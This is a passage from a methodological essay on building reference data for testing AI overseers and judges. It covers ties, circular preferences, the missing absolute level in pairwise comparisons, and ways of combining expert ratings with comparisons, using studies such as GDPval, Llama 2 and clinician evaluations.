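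An AI judge with a tie option may still use it less than people do. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, analyzed about 5,100 comparisons of AI search tools. Voters picked no winner in about 32% of them, while GPT-4.1, judging the same answers, declared a tie in 4.25%. Even if GPT-4.1 had matched every winner the voters picked, it could have agreed with them on at most about 72% of the comparisons.

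### How dropping ties raises agreement

Many studies report agreement only on pairs where both judges picked a winner. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report it with and without ties. Their 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers to 80 questions. The AI judge, GPT-4, saw each pair in both orders, and they counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

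| Who was compared | With ties | Votes | Without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

Part of the increase from 66% to 85% is automatic, because guessing gives 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two. But even after correcting for this, agreement between GPT-4 and people rises from about 49% to 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Dropping ties also raises agreement because it removes the harder pairs. The 66% and 85% figures imply that when GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, the other did too only about a third of the time.

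Dropping ties can also hide differences between overseers. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 84%. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude-v1's verdicts changed with the order of the answers so often that many counted as ties, and the 84% is based on only about half of its verdicts. An overseer that picks a winner only when the better answer is obvious will score well on the pairs it decides. Researchers should report how many pairs remain after they drop ties or, better, report results both with and without ties.

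### Where circular preferences come from

The simplest cause of a circle is noise. Suppose three outputs have a true order and an expert judges each pair separately, picking the better output with probability $p$. A circle appears if she gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, or the reverse. The probability is

$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2 p = p(1-p).$$

If every verdict is random, 25% of sets of three are circular. Under simple assumptions, *GDPval*'s agreement figures suggest an accuracy of $p = 0.82$ for its experts. At that accuracy, noise alone makes 15% of sets circular, and at $p = 0.95$ about 5%. A dataset can therefore contain many circular preferences even if every expert has a consistent view of quality.

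An expert who makes no random mistakes can also produce circular preferences if she weighs several criteria differently from pair to pair. For example, she might choose the more accurate of two summaries, but choose the more complete one when their accuracy differs by only one point.

| Summary | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the accuracy is close and the preferred summary is more complete. But A is two points more accurate than C, so she prefers A to C. She would give the same three verdicts next week. Her rule is defensible, since small differences in accuracy may be hard to measure, but no single score per summary can represent these preferences.

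Circular preferences can also arise when researchers combine experts by majority vote, even if each expert's order is consistent. This can happen when one expert cares most about accuracy, another about completeness and a third about readability.

| Expert's priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

Two of the three experts prefer output A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular. The philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. If three experts ranked three outputs at random, it would occur about 6% of the time.

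*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found the same pattern using criteria as voters instead of people. For each subject in a knowledge test, it compared pairs of AI models on three measures at a time, such as accuracy, speed and output length, and counted each measure as one vote. The paper calls circles widespread when accuracy and efficiency are combined. But it tried every set of three from a list of six measures and counted a subject if any set produced a circle, which makes circles easy to find.

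### What a circle does to scores

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the three experts' majority preferences. Each summary wins three of its six comparisons, and the fitted scores must reproduce these totals. Only equal scores do so, so the model gives each summary a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although all three experts had clear preferences.

An overseer that gives each summary a single score can't match the majority on all three pairs either, however good it is. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, but the majority prefers C to A. An overseer that compares the summaries directly could match all three pairs, because its verdicts don't have to fit on one scale. A reference with many circular preferences therefore favours overseers that make direct comparisons.

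In practice, this limit has little effect on an overseer's score. If every task has three outputs and 5% of the tasks are circular, the highest possible score falls from 100% to 98.3%. The effect is more serious when the overseer has to pick the best output. Whichever of the three summaries above it picks, two of the three experts prefer another.

### How often AI judges go in circles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had AI judges compare answers by sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of the questions when the chatbots were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were circular on 21% to 23% of the questions in every case, near the 25% expected from coin flips.

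Much of this came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or last. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the answers changed at least one verdict on over 96% of the questions. Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced its circles by 17% to 44%, compared with picking an order at random. But some circles remained on questions where no verdict depended on the order, so position bias isn't the only cause. People seem to need the option to declare a tie, but giving the judge that option made circles more common.

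When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the questions, no three of the 20 chatbots formed a circle in their overall win rates. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won half the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Small deviations like this were enough to change rankings that compare every chatbot with the same opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever opponent the researchers used.

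Other studies report higher and lower rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, found circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It seems to leave out cases where one answer wins both of its comparisons, which can't be circular, so its rates should be higher than those of studies that count every set of three. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare all pairs among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 possible sets of three (0.8%) were circular. Among 80 responses, many pairs are far apart and easy to judge. Swapping the order of the two responses never changed the winner when JEV gave its choice a probability above 95%, but changed it 11% of the time when the probability was between 50% and 70%.

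*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to some circular group, not the share of sets of three that are circular. Suppose a judge ranks ten answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Every answer is then part of a circle, so this measure gives 100%, although only 8 of the 120 sets of three are circular. *ELSPR* also treats a tie as a preference in both directions, so a single tie between the first and last answers would have the same effect.

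A low rate of circular preferences doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces any. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five AI models compare the options of multiple-choice questions and scored their consistency on a scale where random verdicts get 59. The models scored between 89 and 97, and GPT-4o scored lowest even though it most often ranked the right answer first. They calculated this score separately for each order of presentation, so a judge that always picked the first option would have looked perfectly consistent.

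All these rates are for AI judges. For human experts, we can only roughly estimate the rate from how accurate single verdicts are. If *GDPval*'s experts are right 82% of the time, the 15% calculated above is plausible when different people judge the three pairs. One expert who judges all three may be more consistent because she remembers her earlier verdicts. A full ranking, which Ouyang and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues asked for, can't show whether one expert's preferences are circular.

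### Error to remove or structure to keep

Yu and colleagues treat circular preferences as a sign of bad data. They find each circular group, rank its answers by number of wins, and discard every verdict that contradicts the ranking. When two answers have the same number of wins, they treat a tie as the correct verdict. This kept about 80% of the verdicts. An AI judge trained on the remaining verdicts placed 50.5% of answers in circular groups, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the verdicts, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. One would expect this gain in consistency with little gain in accuracy if many of the discarded verdicts were noise on close pairs.

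*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that fitting a Bradley–Terry or Davidson model to incompatible preferences forces them into a single order, which can distort the ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes an alternative, Hodge decomposition, which splits the results into a part that fits one ranking and parts that are circular.

In the example from the last section, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A and C split evenly. The log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0 for C over A. If a single scale explained the results, these three numbers would add up to 0. They add up to 2.23, and a third of that, 0.74, is the circular part of each comparison. Subtracting it leaves leads of 0.64 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C, which do fit one scale. The circular part is at least as large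 as any of these leads, so researchers should be wary of using the scores to mark an overseer's choices on these summaries.

The decomposition measures how circular the preferences are but does not identify the cause. Circles caused by noise tend to disappear when the same experts judge the pairs again. If a circle persists, researchers can check whether each expert's own preferences are consistent. If they all are, the circle comes from combining them, and it makes more sense to score the overseer against each expert separately. If the same expert keeps giving circular verdicts, she is probably weighing several criteria, and separate comparisons on accuracy and completeness may resolve the conflict. Filtering is reasonable only for circles caused by noise, and even then, collecting more verdicts is better than discarding some.

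### Why ratings don't show circles

Absolute ratings can't be circular, because numbers always have an order, but averaging them can hide the conflict behind a circle. If the three experts with different priorities give their best summary a 6, the next a 4 and the worst a 2, each summary averages 4. The averages would be the same if all three experts had found every summary mediocre. If researchers keep each expert's own ratings, they can see the spread and even reconstruct the majority's circle.

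An expert with circular preferences is a harder case. When she rates the summaries one at a time, she has to settle on a trade-off between accuracy and completeness, and her ratings don't show that she would weigh them differently when comparing summaries side by side. Researchers can discover this only if she also compares some of the same outputs. *TrustJudge* (2025), which studies AI judges, defines a conflict ratio as the share of pairs on which a judge's scores and comparisons disagree. This ratio counts a preference between two outputs with equal scores as a conflict, but on a five-point scale the difference may just have been too small to change the score. A preference for the lower-scored output does contradict the scores.

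Tie thresholds can also make ratings inconsistent again. If three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first two tie and the last two tie, but the third beats the first. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their threshold is suitable for deciding whether an overseer agrees with the experts on a pair, but it doesn't sort the outputs into groups of equal quality.

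## What a preference leaves out when both outputs are bad

An expert who prefers summary A to summary B may think that both are ready for use or that neither is, and her preference doesn't show which. Suppose two summaries of a drug trial both overstate the dose tenfold. An overseer approves both and gives the better-written one a higher grade. If the expert also prefers that one, the overseer is scored as correct on the pair. Collecting more comparisons or hiring more careful experts won't reveal that the overseer was wrong to approve them, because nobody asked the experts whether either summary was fit for use. Overseer X from the earlier example ranked every within-task pair correctly while accepting three of the four unacceptable outputs.

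Such pairs can make up a large part of a dataset. When Meta collected comparisons to make its Llama 2 chatbot safer, it also recorded whether each answer was safe. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs, only the preferred one in 18%, and neither in 35%. Meta included no pairs in which only the rejected answer was safe. Without the safety labels, the preferences would not show that more than a third of the preferred answers were unsafe. The annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, so that share would probably be lower in ordinary use.

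Some datasets, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*, remove pairs in which both answers are bad. The remaining preferences are cleaner, but an overseer tested on them almost never sees a pair in which it should reject both answers.

### Which uses need order and which need level

How much this matters depends on what the overseer is for. Some jobs only require ranking the outputs for one task. Others require judging how good each output is by a standard that also applies to other tasks.

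| The overseer's job | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among outputs for one task | Pick the best of four drafts for an editor to rework | Order |
| Accept or release an output | Decide whether nurses may use a summary | Level |
| Escalate | Pass a customer's question to a person if no answer is good enough | Level |
| Stop searching | Generate drafts until one is acceptable | Level |
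| Compare across tasks | Find the ten weakest reports among hundreds on different subjects | Level |

A pass/fail verdict at the acceptance bar is enough to decide whether to accept, escalate or stop. Comparing across tasks requires finer grades, because two reports that both fail can be very different in quality.

An overseer's job can change from choosing the best output to deciding whether it is acceptable, without anyone planning it. If a person checks the answer chosen by best-of-N selection, the overseer only has to rank the candidates. If the answer goes straight to a customer, choosing it also means accepting it, even when all the candidates are bad.

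Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied this with a small language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for human labelers, and a continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it positive. They trained a judge on choices that included rejecting both continuations, so a score above zero meant the judge rated a continuation better than nothing. When the judge picked from 32 continuations instead of being given only one, average quality rose, but the number of unacceptable picks that it scored above zero also rose, from 104 to 210.

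This happens because each additional bad candidate gives the judge another chance to overrate one. On a hard prompt, where good candidates are rare, the highest score often belongs to a bad candidate that the judge overrated by chance. Rho and Lee reduced the false acceptances from 210 to 63, with little loss of average quality, by requiring a higher score as the number of candidates grew. The exact counts are doubtful because the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts but reports 88% precision, and 210 false acceptances at that precision would require 1,750 accepted outputs.

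### Why training can often do without the level

Developers have trained successful chatbots on preferences for years, and there is a mathematical reason why the missing level often did no harm. In standard preference training, a model earns a reward for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$ that maximize

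$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize then becomes

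$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The expectation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

Adding a constant $f(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to this prompt multiplies every numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. The factor cancels, so the best policy stays the same.

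For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1. The trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or −9 and −10. Preferences can't distinguish these two cases, because the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant free for each task, but the difference doesn't affect this kind of training.

The argument is sound. An overseer that only supplies rewards for this training can rate every answer to a prompt three points too high without doing harm, so preferences are the right reference for testing it. But the argument doesn't imply that the trained model's answers will be good. If both answers are dangerous, the model will give the less dangerous one 73% of the time and the more dangerous one 27%.

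### Where the argument stops holding

In that example, the model should refuse. Preferences can teach it to do so only if the comparisons include refusals. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes them when it compares several responses to each legal question. If the supplied documents don't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats any attempt. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner and the rest were ties. A preference for declining does give information about absolute quality, because it means the other response is worse than no answer.

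If the developer sets the reward for refusing separately, the constant matters again. Suppose a model starts by giving answers A and B 45% of the time each and refusing 10% of the time. Preferences between A and B imply that A's reward is one point higher, and the developer gives refusals a fixed reward of 0. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the trained model refuses about 6% of the time. With rewards of −4 and −5, it refuses about 90% of the time. The preferences fit both cases equally well, so the developer can't use them to determine which policy is right.

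A fixed threshold causes the same problem, even within training. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During training, the chatbot normally received the helpfulness reward, but it received the safety reward if its answer's safety score was below 0.15 or the prompt was marked as risky. Adding a constant to the safety scores for one prompt could change which reward applied. On test data with safety labels, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. Meta could not have calculated either figure from preferences alone.

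The constant also matters when developers pool rewards from different prompts. If they keep the highest-scoring tenth of all answers for further training, prompts with a large constant will supply too many of those answers. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt. This removes the level, just as standardizing each expert's grades does. Developers can safely use average rewards to compare two models on the same prompts, because the constants cancel, but not to compare models on different prompts.

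Preferences also leave out the size of the gap between answers, which adding a constant doesn't change. The gap matters because a change that improves some answers can make others worse, whereas the derivation assumes that training can find the best policy for every prompt separately. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 prompts while training a model on preferences, and by the end the training loss had become worse on 27 of them. Preferences don't show which of these trade-offs are worthwhile. A model that slightly polishes two answers wins more comparisons than one that corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt.

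The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one answer is from how often people prefer it, but people would almost unanimously reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. They valued replacing an answer that was only a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, and a slightly fuller definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13. The labelers estimated that this question added 6% to 10% to their time. The valuation measures how much an improvement is worth, but doesn't show whether the improved answer is good enough to use.

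*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even unlimited, error-free preferences can leave a trained model far from the best one. Suppose a model can solve problems quickly or carefully, and can't tell in advance which problems are hard. The careful method is slightly worse on many easy problems, because it wastes words on checking, and far better on a few hard ones. Since each problem counts as one win, however large the margin, preferences favour the quick method. The theorem shows that bad cases exist for any model and any training method that uses only preferences, but not how common they are.

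Experiments have given mixed results on whether training works better with pairs of good answers or pairs of bad ones. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 with pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less, keeping the score gaps within pairs similar. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave benchmark results 9.35 points better overall. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only small differences, which favoured good pairs for one model and bad pairs for the other. But the two answers in each of its pairs had identical scores, so the models had little to learn from either set. Neither experiment contradicts the derivation, because the derivation changes the rewards of the same answers, while the experiments compared different answers.

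### How bad the losing work was in GDPval

When experts in *GDPval* preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's, their preference did not show whether the model's work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts in the same occupations to grade GPT-5's losing work.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of grades |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | About 48% |
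| Bad | Not fit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | About 3% |
| Model better | The grader disagreed with the original verdict | 23% |

The paper gives 29% for the two worst grades together, and the figures of 48% and 26% follow by subtraction. An overseer that rejected every losing output would throw away a lot of usable work, while one that accepted them all would release work that experts considered unfit in 29% of cases. The preferences don't distinguish between these outcomes. The 23% mostly reflects noise in single verdicts, and the researchers note that it roughly matches how often experts disagreed in the original comparisons.

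The missing level also affects the paper's estimate of how much time GPT-5 could save. The estimate assumes that an expert reviews the model's work for 109 minutes on average and, if it isn't good enough, spends 404 minutes doing the task herself. Patwardhan and colleagues use GPT-5's win rate of 39.0% as the chance that she accepts the work, and calculate that she would finish 1.12 times as fast as without the model. But an expert who needs usable work could also accept some work that is worse than a colleague's. If all the winning work were usable, and 71% of the rest were too, as the grades suggest, she could accept about 82%. By the same formula, she would work about 2.2 times as fast.

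This higher figure could also be wrong, because the experts graded only the work that had lost. Some of the winning work may also be bad and have won only because the human's work was worse, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis ignores this possibility. The analysis also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 3% of the losing work is catastrophic, a client may need a careful overseer even if most of the work is fine.

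### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

A larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), collected preferences and absolute ratings from the same experts. Its data came from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians judge AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. More than 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers by 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. A rating of −1 means that an answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means a severe failure. The researchers count both as failures.

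For 5,168 comparisons, they could check each clinician's preference against her own ratings of the two answers.

| How she rated the answer she preferred | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The preferred answer was no safer in 46.0% of the comparisons and no more accurate in 39.0%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. But in most of that 46.0%, the clinician rated the two answers equally safe. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more dangerous. When they rated one answer safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time, and when they rated one more accurate, they preferred it about 97% of the time. Because the same clinician gave both judgments, she may have adjusted her ratings to fit her preference, so the two could conflict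 more often than these figures show.

The equal ratings are a bigger problem for a reference made of preferences. Two answers with the same harmlessness rating may both be safe or both be dangerous, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs were of each kind. Its failure rates suggest that the mix varies widely by specialty. In reproductive health, 3.6% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, so few pairs could have contained two failures. When models interpreted electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, 89.9% of answers failed. If each of those answers appeared in the same number of comparisons, at least about 80% of the pairs would consist of two failures, and an expert forced to choose would still have to prefer one answer in each.

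The study also compares how often clinicians preferred each model with how often its answers failed. These are six of the models, with preference scores from a Bradley–Terry model:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
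| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model had the highest failure rate on harmlessness, 18.0%. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with the 7.2% of a "more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. The confidence intervals of the two preference scores overlap. Models with similar preference scores can therefore have very different failure rates, but the contrast doesn't show that clinicians preferred dangerous models to safe ones.

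Even this comparison is uncertain, because the models did not answer identical cases. GPT-4o, for example, had to interpret electrocardiograms, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The paper's summary of the relationship is also unreliable, because one figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the twelve models in the paper's table yield about −0.06, or practically no relationship. The comparisons within pairs deserve more weight, since the same clinician judged both answers to the same question.

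### Missing level and misdirected preferences

These studies mix two faults that have different remedies. The first is that a preference doesn't record how good either output is. If two summaries both give the wrong dose and the expert picks the clearer one, her preference ranks them correctly but doesn't show that both are wrong. The second is a failure of validity, because a preference may follow something other than the quality researchers care about. If the expert picks a fluent summary with the wrong dose over a clumsy one with the right dose, even the ranking is misleading.

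The first fault lets an overseer approve two dangerous answers without losing points, while the second takes points away for correctly picking the safer answer. In the clinicians' comparisons, an overseer that always picked the answer they had rated safer would contradict their preference on about 7% of the pairs with different harmlessness ratings.

Elhassan and colleagues attribute the second fault to surface features such as length. They measured how well features predicted the clinicians' preferences, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. The ratings for harmlessness and accuracy scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588. This small difference is weak evidence that style outweighed safety. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups must largely carry the same information. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in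 medicine, because omitting a warning makes an answer less safe.

Asking experts "Which answer is safer?" instead of "Which is better?" can reduce the influence of fluent writing on their preference, but it doesn't show whether the safer answer is safe enough. An absolute rating can show that, but if experts give only a single overall rating, fluent writing may still raise it. To avoid both problems, experts have to rate safety separately and against a described standard.

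Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the preferences by reversing each one in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculated the ranking of the models. This addresses the second fault but not the first, because a preference between two answers that both scored −2 on both criteria is unchanged. They could show how common the first fault is by reporting how many of the equally rated pairs contained two failures.

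## References that combine ratings and comparisons

Comparisons within a task show which outputs are better, but not whether any of them is good enough. Ratings can show that, but they are often too coarse or noisy to separate similar outputs. An expert who has already read the outputs can give both judgments in little more time than one. Researchers who collect both have to decide which outputs the expert should rate and how to combine the ratings with the comparisons.

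### One rating per task

Overseer X graded the outputs of task 1 correctly but graded every output of task 2 three points too high. If experts only compare outputs within each task, X orders all six pairs correctly, so the comparisons don't reveal the error. If an expert also rates the best output of each task, X's grade will match the rating on task 1 and be three points above it on task 2.

| Output | Experts' rank within the task | Expert's rating | X's grade |
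|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Task 1, B | 2 | – | 5 |
| Task 1, C | 3 | – | 3 |
| Task 2, D | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Task 2, E | 2 | – | 5 |
| Task 2, F | 3 | – | 4 |

The rating of D reveals the three-point error. It also shows that E and F must fail, although nobody rated them, because they rank below D and D's 3 is already short of the 4 an output needs to be used. X accepted D, E and F. The rating of A is less informative, because B and C could still pass or fail. When the overseer's job is to approve outputs, it therefore makes sense to rate from the top of the ranking down until an output fails.

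A single rating can mislead, though, because experts differ in strictness. Hana, the strict expert, and Leo, the lenient one, ranked four outputs in the same order but rated the weakest three points apart. A three-point gap between an overseer's score and an expert's rating on one task could therefore come from a strict expert rather than a lenient overseer. Having the same two or three experts rate outputs from every task helps, because a strict expert would then make X look too generous on task 1 as well.

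### Ratings as comparisons with a threshold

One rating helps so much because it fixes the constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves undetermined in each task. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the output and an imaginary one with the score $\theta_0$. A rating therefore depends on $s_i - \theta_0$. Adding a constant to every score in a task changes this difference but not the difference between two outputs' scores. Since $\theta_0$ is the same for all tasks, the ratings link tasks whose outputs experts never compared with each other.

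Some software also keeps scores finite by adding an imaginary output with made-up wins and losses. Here, those wins and losses come from the experts' ratings. The link depends on the assumption that experts apply the same standard to every task. If they rate code reviews more leniently than drug summaries, the fitted scores for code reviews will be too high.

Researchers can fit all the ratings and comparisons together by choosing the scores that make both most probable. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset for measuring the quality of compressed video, does this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Every rating then has some influence on the scores, including those on which experts disagree.

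### Anchors that experts agree on

Zhao and colleagues used only their most reliable ratings to set the scale of their reference for Chinese paintings. For each combination of genre and quality, such as composition in landscapes, they chose as anchors the paintings on which the experts' ratings differed least, with at most two at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 of the five-point scale.

They then went through the comparisons 150 times with the Elo method, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected. After each pass, they moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target score for its level. Neighbouring levels were 400 Elo points apart. Finally, they converted each painting's Elo score $q$ to the experts' scale:

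$$\text{score} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the pooled anchors from all 15 combinations of genre and quality. A painting with $aq + b = 0$ gets a 3, and values of 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 give 4.0, 4.6 and 4.9. The curve flattens towards the ends of the scale and always stays within it.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Davidson's model, which allows ties, instead of Elo. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the same anchors and 0.282 without anchors. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.995 with anchors and 0.999 without, so the anchors fixed the scale, as intended, and hardly affected the order.

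The agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that the scale is right, because both used the same anchors and the same curve. They would agree just as well if every anchor were a point too high. The average difference of 0.157 also depends on the spacing between levels, which the researchers chose by looking at this kind of agreement. With 1,200 Elo points between levels and a separate curve for each combination, the average difference was 0.241, not far below the figure without anchors. A better test would be to hold back some paintings with reliable ratings and see whether the finished scores predict them.

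The ends of the scale are the least certain because levels 1 and 5 had no anchors. I would trust such a reference for an acceptance bar at 3, but much less for one at 4.7, where the score depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

The finished reference showed that an AI judge was too generous, which rankings alone can't show. The AI model Qwen3-VL-8B gave the paintings an average of 4.48, while the reference average was 2.95. Training the model on majority votes from its own comparisons raised its rank correlation with the reference from 0.504 to 0.628, but its average fell only to 4.27, still about 1.3 points too high.

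The experts' plain average rating was 3.06, so ratings alone would have shown this too. The comparisons add a finer order on the same scale, but they take much more expert time.

Three to six anchors were enough for 50 paintings because a chain of comparisons linked them all. An overseer test would usually need more. If experts compare only the four outputs of each task with one another, no comparisons link the tasks, so each task needs its own anchor, which means a quarter of all outputs must be anchors.

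### Comparing everything with a professional's work

A comparison also shows how good a piece of work is in absolute terms if the quality of the other piece is known. *GDPval* used a professional's work as the known piece. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did the same with 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The professional who had done each project supplied the instructions, the files and the finished work. Half the projects had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours.

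Three evaluators saw an AI agent's work beside the professional's. Each decided whether the agent's work followed the instructions as well as the professional's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the researchers used the majority verdict. In a separate test, evaluators compared the work of two agents, with the professional's work as a guide. They chose the one closer to being acceptable or, if both were acceptable, the better one. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores and set the professionals' score to 1,000.

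The two measures compensated for each other's weaknesses. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%, or about six projects and two. Those counts are too small to rank the agents, but their Elo scores of 509 and 411 showed a clearer difference. Ranking the agents only against each other, though, would not have shown that nearly all the work was unusable.

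However, the Elo scores predicted the success rate poorly. A gap of 491 points implies a success rate of about 6% for Manus, more than twice its actual rate. Levels inferred from comparisons are evidently rough when the outputs are this far below the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded, and 56.9% of the time when comparing two agents. The first figure is weak evidence of reliability, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time by rejecting nearly everything. If agents succeeded on 40% of the projects, random verdicts at that rate would agree only 52% of the time, so high agreement would be much stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

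#### When the professional's work is weak

If the professional's work on task $t$ has quality $h_t$, comparing output $i$ with it measures $s_i - h_t$. Giving all professionals the same score, such as 1,000, assumes that $h_t$ is the same for every task. Suppose the acceptance bar is 4, and the professional's work has quality 6 on one task and 3 on another. An output of quality 5 loses on the first task although it is usable, and an output of quality 3.5 wins on the second although it isn't. An overseer that correctly judged whether each output was usable would be wrong on both according to this reference.

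The "reasonable client" in *Remote Labor Index* is a partial remedy, because it adds a standard that doesn't depend on the professional. But the evaluators gave a single verdict on whether a client would accept the work and whether it was as good as the professional's. The scale has no clear place for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable, and in *GDPval* about half the grades for GPT-5's losing work were of this kind. Asking the two questions separately would take little extra effort, since the evaluators have already looked at the work.

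Another remedy is to have experts rate the professional's work as well. This measures $h_t$ directly and turns the professional's work into an anchor. The experts shouldn't know which piece is the professional's, or they may assume it is good.

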